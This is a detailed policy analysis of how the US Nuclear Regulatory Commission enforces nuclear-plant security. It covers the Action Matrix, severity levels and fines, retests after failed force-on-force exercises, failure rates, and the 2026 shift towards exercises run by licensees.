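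## Enforcement: from notices of violation to shutdown orders

The NRC acts on a licensee's failings through the Action Matrix, which determines how closely it inspects a plant, and through traditional enforcement, an older system in which it gives a violation a severity level and can then issue a notice, a fine or an order. The NRC calls an action "escalated" if it involves a finding above Green or a violation above severity level IV, so a Green finding for a lost exercise does not qualify.

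### The Action Matrix

The current matrix is in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), a manual chapter that took effect on 14 May. The matrix has five columns, and a plant moves to a higher one as its performance declines.

| Column | What puts a plant there | Main NRC response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Only Green results, or White findings that the licensee identified itself | Routine inspections |
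| 2. Regulatory response | One or more other White results | Supplemental inspection 95001 |
| 3. Degraded performance | One Yellow result | Supplemental inspection 95002 |
| 4. Multiple/repetitive degraded cornerstone | Two or more Yellow results, or one Red | Supplemental inspection 95003, a confirmatory action letter and possibly an order |
| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the licensee can or will operate safely | Shutdown order |

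The supplemental inspections get broader with each column. In a 95001 inspection, the NRC reviews the licensee's analysis of what went wrong and its plan to fix it. A 95002 inspection adds an independent check of how far the problem extends. In a 95003 inspection, the NRC examines the breadth and depth of the plant's problems and assesses its safety culture, the attitudes and habits that affect how people handle risk. More senior officials also become involved, from a branch chief in Column 2 to the Commission, which meets with the licensee in Column 4.

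A finding counts from the start of the quarter in which inspectors present it to the licensee as an apparent violation. If they present it in May and the NRC confirms a White grade in August, the plant is in Column 2 from 1 April until it passes the supplemental inspection. Two Yellow findings whose periods overlap put a plant in Column 4, even if the first has closed by the time the NRC confirms the second.

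The Commission relaxed the criteria in January 2026. Safford recorded two changes, which the NRC added to the manual in May. Several White results could previously move a plant to Column 3, but now a plant can have any number of them and remain in Column 2. White findings that the licensee identified itself no longer move the plant to a different column, although the NRC still inspects the repair. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, describes the second change as an incentive for licensees to find their own problems.

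In March the Commission approved new criteria for deciding whether an issue is more than minor. According to Morgan Lewis, inspectors will record fewer Green findings as a result. Green findings never move a plant out of Column 1, but they can add up to a "cross-cutting theme", which the NRC records when a site has 20 findings within a year linked to human performance, or 12 linked to how it identifies and resolves problems. If the theme persists through three consecutive assessments, the NRC opens a formal issue and may later ask for a safety culture assessment. With fewer Green findings, sites will reach these thresholds less often. The Commission had already told the staff in January to reconsider them.

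The May edition is inconsistent about a Yellow result that stays open for a long time. In the table, only a second Yellow or a Red result puts the plant in Column 4. But the instructions for quarterly reviews also put a plant there once a cornerstone has been degraded for more than five quarters.

Few plants reach the higher columns of the matrix. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported that 90 of the 95 reactors in the programme were in Column 1 for 2025. The other five were in Column 2: Hope Creek, South Texas Project unit 2, VC Summer and both units at Watts Bar. The NRC issued no security finding above Green that year, so no new security finding put any of the five in Column 2.

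### Severity levels and civil penalties

At reactors, the NRC uses severity levels for violations that a colour doesn't adequately describe. These are violations that were wilful, interfered with the NRC's oversight or had actual consequences for safety or security. The NRC defines the levels by the harm that a violation caused or could have caused:

- **Severity level I:** serious consequences.
- **Severity level II:** significant consequences.
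- **Severity level III:** moderate consequences.
- **Severity level IV:** little or no potential consequence, but more than a minor concern.

The same event can receive both a severity level and a colour. If a manager knowingly leaves a camera broken, the NRC can grade the gap in surveillance by colour and the wilful violation by severity level.

The NRC's main sanctions are a notice of violation (a formal citation for breaking a requirement), a civil penalty (a fine) and an order to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026), the NRC generally treats severity level IV violations as "noncited", so it records them without issuing a notice. The NRC can also bar individuals from the industry, permanently or for a fixed period.

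More serious or repeated violations can lead to further inspections. The NRC may send inspectors back after any severity level I or II violation, after two level III violations within a year, or after three level IV violations within a year that are of the same type, such as wilful violations. Noncited violations count towards the three.

The maximum penalty is $372,240 per violation per day. The NRC normally adjusts this amount for inflation each year, but it made no change for 2026 because the 2025 government shutdown left it without the October price data it needed (NRC, notice of 1 June 2026).

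Suppose the licensee of the invented plant with the storage building discovers the blind strip and leaves it unguarded for the five months it takes to build the barrier, and the NRC treats this as one violation lasting 150 days. Under this ceiling, the maximum penalty would be 150 × $372,240, or $55,836,000.

An actual fine could be much smaller than the legal maximum for every day of a violation, because the NRC's Enforcement Policy contains a table of base penalties. A fine of $372,240, the maximum for a single day, might not be enough to deter the licensee. The extra guard post in the invented case took 3,600 hours, so leaving it empty would save $288,000 at an assumed cost of $80 an hour. The fine is larger than that saving, but if the licensee put the chance of being fined below about 77%, the expected fine would be less than the cost of the guards. The licensee would still have to consider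 extra inspections, a larger fine for several days, or an order.

Safford recorded the Commission's approval of a revision to the Enforcement Policy in November 2025, and the revised policy is dated 24 February 2026. The NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) shows that the agency updated its detailed guidance to match in July. Under the new definitions, White means low significance instead of low to moderate, and Yellow means moderate instead of substantial.

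### Confirmatory action letters and orders

A confirmatory action letter records what a licensee has agreed to do. Because the licensee consents, the NRC does not have to prove a violation first. The NRC must, at a minimum, issue one to every plant in Column 4 after the 95003 inspection. The letter should state as clearly and objectively as possible which improvements the plant must make to leave the column. The plant stays there until it meets those terms, even if all the original findings have closed.

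The NRC can issue an order without the licensee's agreement, either because of a violation or because of a problem with public health and safety or the common defence and security. The second ground could justify an order after a failed exercise even if the failure itself was not a violation.

Normally a licensee can contest an order before it takes effect. But the NRC's rule on orders, 10 CFR 2.202, has long allowed the agency to make an order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the violation was wilful. The licensee then has to comply while it challenges the order. A licensee that refused to cover a route to the reactor that its guards could not defend would be an obvious candidate for such an order.

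For a plant in Column 4, the NRC can demand information or issue an order, including a shutdown order, but it doesn't have to do either. It can act before it finishes the 95003 inspection, and the manual recommends early sampling to help decide whether the plant should keep running.

Column 5 has no numerical threshold. The NRC puts a plant there if it lacks reasonable assurance that the licensee "can or will" conduct its activities in a way that protects public health and safety. The manual gives examples:

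- several escalated violations of the licence, regulations or orders;
- a loss of confidence that the licensee can keep the plant within its design basis, the conditions it must be able to withstand;
- a pattern of management failing to prevent earlier significant problems from recurring.

Violations with severity levels can therefore contribute to a Column 5 decision, although they do not determine a plant's place in the lower columns. The NRC expects a plant to pass through Column 4 first but does not require it. Once a plant is in Column 5, the manual requires the NRC to issue a shutdown order.

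A licensee may also shut down voluntarily to deal with its problems. The NRC can then record the restart conditions in a confirmatory action letter or impose them by order. If the agency places the plant under its special process for troubled plants that have shut down, the regional administrator authorises the restart by letter, sometimes with the approval of the Commission or the executive director.

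### How a lost exercise can lead beyond Green

At the invented plant with the blind strip, the loss itself brings a Green finding at most. Several routes to a stronger response remain.

The missing security review may be a separate violation that made the loss possible. If the NRC treats it as a deficiency in its own right and grades it White, the plant moves to Column 2 and receives a 95001 inspection. That move may now depend on who identified the problem. The revised exercises encourage licensees to find their own deficiencies, and a licensee might argue that it identified the blind strip in its critique after the exercise. If the NRC accepts that argument, the plant stays in Column 1, even though the weakness was found only because mock attackers exploited it in front of federal inspectors. In January the Commission told the staff to define a licensee-identified White finding clearly,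 so the outcome depends on how the staff apply that definition.

Wilfulness would change the case more. If emails showed that the security manager had known about the strip months earlier and ignored it to avoid paying for another post, the NRC could give the violation a severity level, whatever colour it assigned to the weakness.

The NRC can also assign a severity level to false information, because it interferes with the agency's oversight of the plant. If a licensee tells inspectors that it has posted a guard behind the building and the post is empty, the false statement may lead to a heavier sanction than the failed exercise. The NRC relies on licensees' records to check repairs after its inspectors leave, and a false record can do more damage when the agency depends more heavily on those records.

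A long-running case is most likely to escalate if the licensee fails to correct the weakness. In a letter to Congress, the NRC (2025) stated that when inspectors identify a security finding, the agency "ensures" that the licensee uses adequate temporary protection until it fixes the problem. A licensee that neither provides this protection nor fixes the problem could face a new violation for the uncorrected weakness. If this happened repeatedly, the NRC could conclude that management was unable to prevent serious problems from recurring, one of the examples given for Column 5.

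In rare cases, the NRC's executive director for operations may approve a stronger or weaker response than the plant's column in the matrix calls for. The manual's example is a type of finding that the grading process did not anticipate. The agency could use this power after a disastrous exercise that resulted only in a Green finding, but it would have to inform the Commission and publish its reasons, except for sensitive security information.

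The May edition of the manual still has an instruction for closing findings above Green that relate to "force-on-force exercise deficiencies", and closing one may require another exercise. This implies that the NRC still considered higher grades possible for such deficiencies, even though it had graded every loss since 2018 as Green.

### Uranium fuel plants

The two uranium fuel plants are outside the Reactor Oversight Process, so the NRC gives their violations severity levels instead of colours. It also has no performance indicators for them, so it could not place them in the Action Matrix as it does reactors. Senior NRC managers can instead discuss a fuel plant with significant problems at their annual review meeting.

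The difference could matter after a lost exercise. At a fuel plant, no rule makes the result Green automatically, so the NRC would have to identify a violation and then judge its actual and potential consequences. A mock theft of enough uranium for a weapon might justify a high severity level, because the definitions cover potential as well as actual harm. But the NRC could also decide that the weakness behind the loss had little potential consequence and assign severity level IV.

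In 2025 the NRC conducted six security inspections at the two plants and found three violations, all at severity level IV and all concerning access control. The NRC found no violations in its one force-on-force inspection at a fuel plant that year.

### The escalated security actions of 2025

The NRC took two escalated security actions in 2025, both for violations above severity level IV at nuclear power plants. The public report to Congress does not identify the plants, describe the violations, or state whether the NRC imposed fines. Those details are in a nonpublic enclosure.

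The NRC also recorded two ineffective exercises that year, but they may not be connected to the two escalated actions. Both exercises resulted in Green findings, whereas the escalated actions involved severity-level violations. A separate violation behind one of the failed exercises could have led to an escalated action, but that action could equally have come from another part of the security programme. The public figures divide the 61 power-plant findings by inspection area, including 41 in cybersecurity and five in force-on-force inspections, but do not identify the areas of the two escalated violations.

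For 2024, the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* also lists two escalated actions, one for a finding above Green and one for a violation above severity level IV. No exercise was ineffective that year, so a plant can face escalated security enforcement without failing one. Across all the areas it regulates, the NRC took 71 escalated actions in 2025 and 73 in 2024, according to Morgan Lewis. Those totals include actions against individuals and companies without a licence.

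### What the public cannot see

The NRC withholds details of security weaknesses so that attackers cannot use them. Its public assessment letters may state that a plant has at least one security result above Green, but not how many such results it has or their colour. It discusses the details with licensees in closed meetings. A plant that reaches Column 3, 4 or 5 solely because of security does not need the formal public meeting that safety problems would require. When a security problem moves a plant to a higher column, the NRC still notifies state governors, and from Column 3 it also notifies Congress and the Department of Homeland Security.

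Outsiders can sometimes infer more than is in the letters. If a plant is in Column 3 and has no safety result above Green, it must have a Yellow security result, because several White results can no longer put it there. The public still would not know whether the problem was a blind strip, an unlocked gate or a hacked alarm. Someone looking for plants where a lost exercise led to escalated enforcement could therefore identify a plant without learning whether the exercise contributed.

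The NRC has good reason to keep a weakness secret while it remains open, because publishing the location of a blind strip would help an attacker. That reason is weaker once the licensee has built the barrier. Some details would still be sensitive because other plants may use similar defences, but the NRC could perhaps publish the type of violation and the size of any fine after a delay. Without that information, outsiders cannot judge whether a penalty fits the failure or whether the NRC treats similar plants consistently. Congress can judge this better because it receives the nonpublic enclosure.

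Changes to the oversight rules may also become harder to track. In January the Commission decided that its staff could change the Reactor Oversight Process without its approval, as long as they informed the commissioners. They can give notice in an information paper or in a note to the commissioners' assistants, and Morgan Lewis points out that the NRC does not always publish those notes.

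## Retesting after a failed exercise

After a failed exercise, the licensee needs to find out whether its repair works, most directly by defending against another mock attack. Rules that took effect in January 2026 require the NRC to follow up every ineffective or indeterminate exercise with a "re-visit action". These rules are in Part II of Appendix E, the same procedure that makes every lost exercise a Green finding. Since July 2026 it has been doubtful whether the NRC still applies them.

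### What the January 2026 rules require

After an ineffective exercise, the NRC must review the licensee's corrective actions and conduct one new exercise. Inspectors cannot skip the second mock attack, even if the corrective actions look convincing on paper.

For an indeterminate exercise, the follow-up depends on how much the inspectors managed to learn:

| Usable observations | Problems during the exercise | Re-visit action |
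|---|---|---|
| None | Any that left the outcome unclear | New NRC-conducted exercise |
| Some | Several failings by the guard force, or significant controller errors | NRC observes a licensee-run exercise |
| Some | Failings by individual guards, or one or more controller errors | Review of corrective action measures |

Only the first row is a firm rule. The other two are examples, and the inspection team chooses between them with advice from NRC managers. A single serious controller error could fit either category.

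The NRC's *Analysis of Indeterminate Exercise Outcomes* lists 34 indeterminate exercises from 2006 to 2018 and describes the kinds of problem that spoiled them. In the early years, the causes were usually poor control of the exercise and too many safety or administrative pauses. All four cases in 2012 and 2013 came from controllers who were badly trained or performed badly. In 2014, a guard helped to defeat the attackers from a position that the licensee had planned and practised but had left out of its written strategy. Inspectors presumably learned a lot from that exercise, so under the 2026 rules a review of the corrected strategy might have been enough. An exercise that stopped every few minutes because the laser gear kept failing would probably need a complete repeat.

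### If the plant loses again

A second loss is rated Green, like the first, but inspectors may look into whether the earlier repair failed or helped cause the loss, or whether the new problem is unrelated to the repair.

The invented plant, which built a barrier to close the blind strip behind its storage building, might lose its retest in several ways:

- The attackers come along the strip again and cross the barrier in half the time its designers expected. The repair has failed.
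- The barrier holds up the attackers but also blocks the route that the guards use to reach the pumps. The repair has contributed to the loss.
- The attackers enter from the other side of the site, where a door gives way too quickly. The barrier may be perfectly good, but the plant has a second weakness.

In the last case, the door may have been weak during the first exercise too, when the attackers had no reason to try it because the strip was easier. The licensee would then need to replace the door and also check the rest of the site for similar weaknesses.

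Inspectors also decide what further inspection the plant needs. They can conduct another exercise, observe one that the licensee runs, or review how the licensee has dealt with wider problems in its security programme. The procedure is not completely clear about how much choice they have. One part requires a new NRC-conducted exercise after any ineffective result, which should include a failed retest, but the part on retests lists another exercise only as one of the options to consider. Neither part limits the number of retests or prescribes a tougher response to a third failure than to a second.

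### When the retest has to happen

Neither Part II nor section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act sets a deadline for a retest. A plant that was never retested would still face its next regular exercise, since these take place every three years. The NRC may have set a shorter limit in its detailed inspection procedure, but it restricts that document to official use.

A very early retest might not test the lasting repair. If the mock attackers return to the invented plant in the sixth week, long before the barrier is finished, they will face the temporary guard. A win for the plant would show that the temporary protection can work, but the barrier would still be untested. If the NRC waits for the barrier, it can test the lasting repair, but the plant will have relied on untested temporary protection for five months. Part II does not specify the order, but it pairs the new exercise with a review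 of corrective measures, which suggests that the NRC expects to see the repair first.

### What a passed retest shows

If a site would lose a fraction *p* of a long series of similar, independent attacks, its probability of passing one retest is 1 − *p*. A site that would lose three attacks in ten before a repair still has a 70% chance of passing if the repair changes nothing.

The same reasoning gives an upper bound on a site's probability of failure after it passes several exercises in a row. If a site fails each exercise with probability *p*, its chance of passing *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the exact 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). A site with a higher probability of failure would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all *n* exercises.

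| Straight passes | 95% upper bound on the share of attacks the site would lose |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | Just under 10% |

One pass therefore rules out very little. The 95% in the first row means only that a single pass cannot rule out that the site loses most attacks, not that it probably does. At one exercise every three years, a site would need 84 years to collect 29 passes, and its guards, buildings and equipment would have changed many times by then.

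The calculation also assumes that the attacks are alike, so the choice of scenario matters. Suppose attackers using the blind strip would have won nine times in ten before the repair. If the barrier is useless, a retest along the strip will expose it nine times in ten, which makes a single exercise quite a good test of the barrier. But if the attackers come from the other side of the site, where the guards have always been strong, the plant will probably pass whether the barrier works or not.

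Part II doesn't specify whether the retest should repeat the original attack. Repeating it checks whether the licensee fixed the weakness, but the licensee can prepare for it. A new attack tests more of the defence but may not test the fix. The NRC cannot do both properly in a single exercise.

Real attackers would also choose their own time and route, while the licensee knows the date of the retest and some of its staff see the plan. A site's chance of losing a real attack could be higher than its record in exercises suggests. (It could also be lower, if the simulations happen to favour the attackers.)

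### What inspection adds

Inspectors learn more from a retest than who won. They can see how early the guards detected the attack, how long the barrier delayed it and whether the guards reached their positions with seconds or minutes to spare. A plant that stopped the attackers at the fence with two minutes to spare has given much better evidence of its security than one that won because an attacker tripped, even though each passed once.

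Parts of the defence can also be tested many more times than the whole. Staff can walk through an alarm's detection zone a hundred times in a few days. If the alarm detects every crossing, the upper bound on its failure rate under those conditions is about 3%, by the same formula. The licensee can also time how long the barrier takes to breach and have each shift practise the run to the strip. If every part has a comfortable margin, there is good reason to trust the repair after a single exercise.

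But links that work separately can fail together. For example, guards may run to the right place and block each other's line of fire. The NRC reported in its February 2026 background note that exercises had led it to advise licensees on how guards move and identify targets, so that they do not shoot at their own side. It also reported that exercises still revealed weaknesses that inspectors could not readily find in security plans and other documents, and that its teams continued to find deficiencies at sites that had already been through several inspections and exercises. A review of corrective measures is therefore poor evidence without the new exercise, and vice versa.

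### The staff's case for two exercises

Soon after the NRC began holding one exercise per inspection, its staff asked to go back to two. In the February 2026 proposal, King argued that a single exercise may end quickly, involve few of the guards and test only one narrow line of attack. A pause or a faulty simulation also matters more when there is no second exercise to compare it with. If something prevented the NRC from judging the plant's defence, inspectors would have to come back, whereas with two exercises they might get what they needed on the same visit. In return, the staff would have dropped the separate observation of a licensee-run exercise.

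A second exercise provides a modest statistical gain, since passing both lowers the upper bound on a site's failure rate only from 95% to 78%. It is more useful for catching a weak plant. A site that would lose three attacks in ten has a 30% chance of losing a single exercise, but a 51% chance of losing at least one of two. If the second attack uses a different route, inspectors also see parts of the defence that the first one did not test.

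Avoiding return visits is a weaker reason for a second exercise than the extra evidence it provides. King estimated that the second exercise would take about 32 hours of inspectors' time, and his figures imply 112 to 176 hours for an inspection with one exercise. The NRC inspects about 18 of the 55 operating plants each year, so a second exercise at each would take 576 hours. If a return visit takes as long as an ordinary one-exercise inspection, the second exercises would have to prevent between three and five return visits a year to save as much time as they take. The NRC recorded only two indeterminate exercises in the three years from 2016 to 2018. This comparison leaves out travel and the cost to licensees and mock attackers of assembling everyone again, which could change the result.

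Some companies in the industry saw the proposal as a step backwards and an increase in oversight, because they thought one exercise and one observation already gave the NRC enough opportunities to judge their strategies. Others preferred to have both exercises in one inspection. The Commission kept the single exercise, and the only reason given in Safford's memorandum is consistency with current practice.

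### From NRC exercises to licensee-run exercises

The NRC conducts one exercise at each plant during the current three-year cycle, which runs from 2026 to 2028. When NRC staff inspect a licensee's own exercise during this cycle, the Commission wants them to try using fewer inspectors, using more technology, and sampling what the guards, attackers and controllers do.

After the cycle ends, the NRC is to observe a single licensee-run exercise instead of conducting its own. The staff must send the Commission an information paper with a transition plan by June 2028, about six months before the new arrangement would begin. The plan must consider experience with both kinds of exercise in the meantime.

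The equipment may be one of the harder problems. If a licensee's laser gear missed some of the attackers' shots, the plant could pass an exercise it should have failed. The NRC's staff once studied whether licensees could use their own gear in NRC-led exercises and found that the sets differed too much in safety and capability. They dropped the idea after the Nuclear Energy Institute told them the industry preferred the NRC's gear. The Commission has now told the staff to work with outside parties on the effects of moving away from that gear and the NRC's mock attackers.

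NRC official Jeremy Groom defended the greater role for licensees in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), arguing that they know their plants better than the NRC does and can make the scenarios more realistic. He said the NRC would still choose the target. Critics of the decision included the Union of Concerned Scientists, in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026).

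A passed retest would probably mean less if the licensee designed the scenario, because it could use its knowledge of the plant to avoid a hard scenario as well as to write one. A series of passes puts a bound on the failure rate only for attacks like those tested, and attacks designed entirely by the licensee may have little in common with what a hostile planner would choose.

### Whether the retest is still mandatory

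Part II requires a new exercise only when the first one has a formal result that triggers it. Under the reform approved in April, exercises no longer have formal results, so Part II does not require a plant that loses an exercise to hold another.

King's paper relies on the licensee's corrective action programme and the NRC's "normal inspection sampling" rather than another mandatory exercise. The sampling may miss a particular repair. Under a new annual inspection, the NRC's resident inspectors also look at how licensees resolve security deficiencies. They could see that the barrier is standing and ask the guards about it, but they would not find out whether the guards would now win an exercise. King acknowledged that people might see the reform as making licensees less accountable for correcting problems found in exercises.

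However, an exercise that produces no usable result may have to be repeated. King wrote that, with only one exercise, reinspection "would be necessary" if problems prevented the NRC from evaluating the plant's ability to defend itself, because section 170D requires that evaluation. A plant that clearly loses has still been evaluated, so the law requires a repair but not a new exercise to show that the repair works.

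The mandatory retest after a loss has therefore probably ended for reactors, but the public record isn't enough to confirm this. The new force-on-force procedure, which the NRC's list of inspection procedures marks as official use only, may contain its own retest rule. The NRC can also choose to hold another exercise, for instance before it closes a separate finding above Green. It is also unclear what happens to a plant that lost in the spring of 2026, when Part II clearly applied, and was still building its repair in July. Neither King's proposal nor the Commission's decision covers that case.

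Suppose the plant with the blind strip fails its exercise in August 2026 and finishes the barrier in January 2027. Without a mandatory retest, its next regular exercise of this kind could come as late as August 2029, and the licensee will run that one while the NRC only observes. The licensee may test the barrier in its own exercises before then, possibly with inspectors watching. But unless the NRC decides to return, mock attackers following an NRC plan may never try to cross it.

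## How often plants fail, and whether failure should count against them

The importance of the probable end of mandatory retests depends partly on how often plants fail the exercises. The NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025: one each in 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2023, two each in 2022 and 2025, and none in 2020 or 2024.

### The record since 2018

Calculating rates from those counts requires the number of exercises, which the NRC reported to Congress for 2023, 2024 and 2025.

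| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 18 | 19 | 18 | 55 |
| Exercises held | 35 | 38 | 33 | 106 |
| Effective | 33 | 34 | 30 | 97 |
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Indeterminate | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Ineffective | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Plants lost 3 of 106 exercises, or 2.8%. Most inspections included two exercises, so the rate per inspection is higher, at 3 of 55, or 5.5%, assuming that the two losses in 2025 happened at different plants. The rate per inspection was zero in 2024 and 11% in 2025.

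Only a rough estimate is possible for the earlier years. At about 18 inspections a year, eight losses in eight years would be 5.6% of inspections, but the pandemic disrupted the inspection schedule and the number of plants has changed.

Lyman (2026) writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that "about five to ten percent" of plants still fail each year. Lyman is director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC's security oversight. The recent average is at the bottom of his range, and counting the marginal exercise of 2025 as a failure would raise the average to 7.3%. The two years without a failure fall below his range, but he was describing the whole period since 2005, and the earlier years may have been worse.

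Three failures are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for 3 of 55 runs from about 1% to 15%. The five indeterminate exercises also add uncertainty. If plants would have lost all five, the loss rate would be 7.5% of exercises instead of 2.8%.

### The programme of the 1990s

The NRC has staged mock attacks at power plants since 1991, according to Nuclear News. Its programme in the 1990s was called the Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation. By Lyman's account, it had tested 57 of the 68 operating plants by 1998, and the attackers had succeeded at 27 of them (47%), even though the owners had strengthened their defences before the tests.

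The number of plants tested is plausible. Testing 57 plants in about seven years means roughly eight a year, which fits the NRC's statement that it used to visit each site about once every eight years. But this does not show how many plants failed, and the NRC's reports to Congress for 2023 and 2025 do not go back that far. The figure of 27 failures is best treated as a well-informed critic's count.

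Lyman writes that the results embarrassed the industry, which pressed the NRC to end the programme, and that the NRC did so in summer 1998. Captain David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL who led the evaluations, filed an internal dissent that August. Other NRC staff endorsed it, but senior managers would not reverse the decision. The dissenters then went to the press, and the NRC had to restore the programme, though it also started a review and planned new rules for a successor programme.

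The plant owners and the Nuclear Energy Institute proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC observed. Orrik dissented again, calling this "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". According to Lyman, the NRC was on course to adopt the plan anyway until the attacks of September 2001 made weakening security politically unpopular. Edward Markey, then a congressman, campaigned for a legal requirement, and Congress passed section 170D in 2005.

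### Why the two periods are hard to compare

A fall from 47% to about 5% is much too large to be chance. But Lyman's older figure is a percentage of plants, and a plant that faces several attacks in one evaluation has several chances to fail. A plant that loses 15% of the time has a 48% chance of losing at least once in four attacks. With two attacks, a loss rate of about 27% gives a similar result. Both rates are far above the recent 2.8%, so the number of attacks cannot explain the whole difference.

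The tests also changed in ways that push the figures in opposite directions. After 2001 the NRC increased the size of the force that plants had to defeat. If nothing else had changed, the defences would have improved by more than the failure rates suggest. However, the NRC supplied the attackers in the 1990s, with help from contractors who had special forces experience, and the industry has managed the mock adversary teams since then. If those teams attacked less inventively, part of the improvement came from an easier opponent.

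Guards have also had more practice, because the NRC now inspects plants every three years instead of every eight. That practice improves security much more if guards learned to fight better than if they only learned what the exercises are like.

It is even harder to tell whether the consequences of failure made plants more secure. That would require comparing plants or years with heavier and lighter consequences, but every failure since 2018 brought the same Green finding. The July 2026 reform removed that finding, which could have allowed a comparison, but the NRC stopped assigning formal outcomes to exercises at the same time. King told the Commission that the annual report to Congress would therefore need a new format.

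Losing that series also makes it harder to notice a decline in performance, and the Commission wants the staff to respond promptly to such declines. A rise in failed exercises would have been an obvious but slow warning. If the true failure rate per inspection doubled to 11%, the NRC would still have about a one in seven chance of seeing three or fewer failures in a three-year cycle.

The total number of security findings is not a good substitute, because it depends on how the NRC inspects. It fell from 168 in 2023 to 123 in 2024 and 64 in 2025. The NRC attributes the last drop partly to its shift towards more selective inspections. In June 2025 it told inspectors to check only the minimum number of samples at each plant unless poor performance justified more. The government shutdown that autumn also interrupted inspections for six weeks.

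### The case for dropping the result

King blamed the old labels for the "win or lose" mindset and for disputes over scenarios, and he argued that simulation can distort the result. Industry representatives also wanted the change, and told the staff that removing exercises from the grading process would emphasise better defences "rather than 'pass/fail' outcomes".

Jeremy Groom, the NRC official who defended the reform in Nuclear News, said that without labels both sides think more about what they can gain from an exercise and less about who won. This is plausible, because licensees can challenge a scenario in the weeks before the exercise, and a licensee that expects a finding if it loses has a reason to challenge every difficult feature. But neither Groom nor King offered figures on how many disputes the labels had caused, or how often a dispute had made an exercise easier.

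The drawbacks King himself listed also suggest that the quarrels may continue. He warned that scenarios written by licensees could vary in quality across the industry and create "a new escalation path" for disagreements with the NRC. The NRC may now have to object that a licensee's scenario is too easy, whereas in the past a licensee objected that the NRC's was too hard.

Good evidence shows that simulation distorts some exercises. The NRC counted 21 indeterminate exercises from 2006 to 2010, 13 from 2011 to 2018, and four in 2024. However, the distortion does not always hurt the licensee. Some exercises became indeterminate because the guards won with improvised tactics.

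The NRC could also already call a badly distorted exercise indeterminate and not count it as a loss. King's argument is strongest for exercises with less serious distortions. A long pause, for example, might give the attackers time to regroup without spoiling the exercise enough to void it, and the licensee would then receive a finding partly because of the pause. Such cases support letting inspectors explain or discount a doubtful loss, but they hardly justify an end to recording clear losses.

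The staff modelled the licensee's new role on two other NRC programmes, emergency exercises and the licensing examinations for reactor operators. In both, the plant can prepare the test and the NRC reviews it. An emergency exercise, though, simulates an accident rather than an attacker looking for the plant's weakest point. The operator examination is an awkward precedent for dropping results, because candidates can fail it.

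The reform removes the finding for a lost exercise, but inspectors will probably still have other problems to record. Force-on-force inspections at reactors produced nine findings in 2023 and 2025 combined, while plants lost only three exercises. Most of the findings must therefore have concerned something else, and inspectors can still issue findings of that kind.

The reform also saves inspectors' time. King put the existing force-on-force inspection at 393 hours and the new one, with a single exercise, at 176 hours at most. A cut of more than half has some appeal to an agency under orders to reduce burdens, regardless of how the labels affect people's mindset.

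### The case against licensee-run exercises

Lyman objects mainly to the arrangement planned for after 2028, when the NRC will only observe an exercise that the licensee conducts. He regards it as the industry's old self-assessment plan. In a statement for the Union of Concerned Scientists in April 2026, he called the future exercises a "stage-managed event" and compared them to professional wrestling.

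The arrangement closely resembles the old plan, since in both the plant runs the exercise and the NRC watches. The current cycle resembles the old plan less, because the NRC still conducts one exercise at each plant and, as it has stressed, keeps the authority to review and approve a scenario the licensee writes.

Lyman's description of NRC inspectors as passive observers is too strong, at least for how they have worked so far. The NRC already observed licensee-run exercises as part of its inspections of protective strategies. Inspectors had to check that the scenario was a realistic challenge, with credible tactics and routes, and that the licensee kept artificial features to a minimum. In 2023 and 2025, the NRC completed 37 of these inspections, which produced 16 findings, and 36 force-on-force inspections, which produced nine. The comparison is imperfect because the protective-strategy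 inspections also covered plans, procedures and training records, and faults in records are easier to find than faults in a strategy.

Comparing loss rates would be more useful. If plants lose 3% of the exercises the NRC runs and almost none of those they run themselves, Lyman is probably right that self-run tests are easier. Outsiders cannot make this comparison because the NRC's reports to Congress for 2023 and 2025 do not give outcomes for self-run exercises. The NRC could do so before it finishes the transition plan in 2028.

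The exercises are already losing some of their independence. The industry is drafting the scoring method that will limit how complex a scenario can be, and the NRC staff will evaluate it before endorsing it. The method is based on one that the Department of Energy uses, but the department tests government sites. Lyman also objects to a proposed rule that he says would redefine radiological sabotage. Under that definition, guards could fail to prevent a meltdown as severe as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and the NRC would not call it sabotage if the projected radiation doses to the public stayed within limits. If he is right about the rule's effect, plants could have fewer targets to defend, and some attacks that would have counted as successful no longer would.

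The staff partly anticipated Lyman's criticism. Their list of drawbacks includes concerns about independence, conflicts of interest and accountability, but King presented these mostly as perceptions that clear communication could address. A licensee that designs its own test has a conflict of interest however well the NRC explains the arrangement. The NRC can limit that conflict by rejecting weak scenarios, but only if its inspectors have the time and skill to recognise them.

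### How the Commission went further than its staff

In July 2025 the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to eliminate NRC-led exercises at operating plants. According to the NRC, the institute repeated the request in September but added a fallback, in which the NRC would set the main features of a scenario, the licensee would write the details, and the NRC would approve the final version. King's proposal resembled the fallback, with two NRC-run exercises in each inspection.

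The Commission accepted the larger role for licensees in the current cycle and then ordered the change that the industry had originally wanted. Lyman points out that the staff had not offered that option. Safford's memorandum, which went to all five commissioners, does not give a vote tally, individual views or a reason for ending NRC-run exercises. The NRC released the commissioners' voting record as a separate document, *VR-SECY-26-0015* (2026), on 3 April.

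### Whether the changes fit the statute

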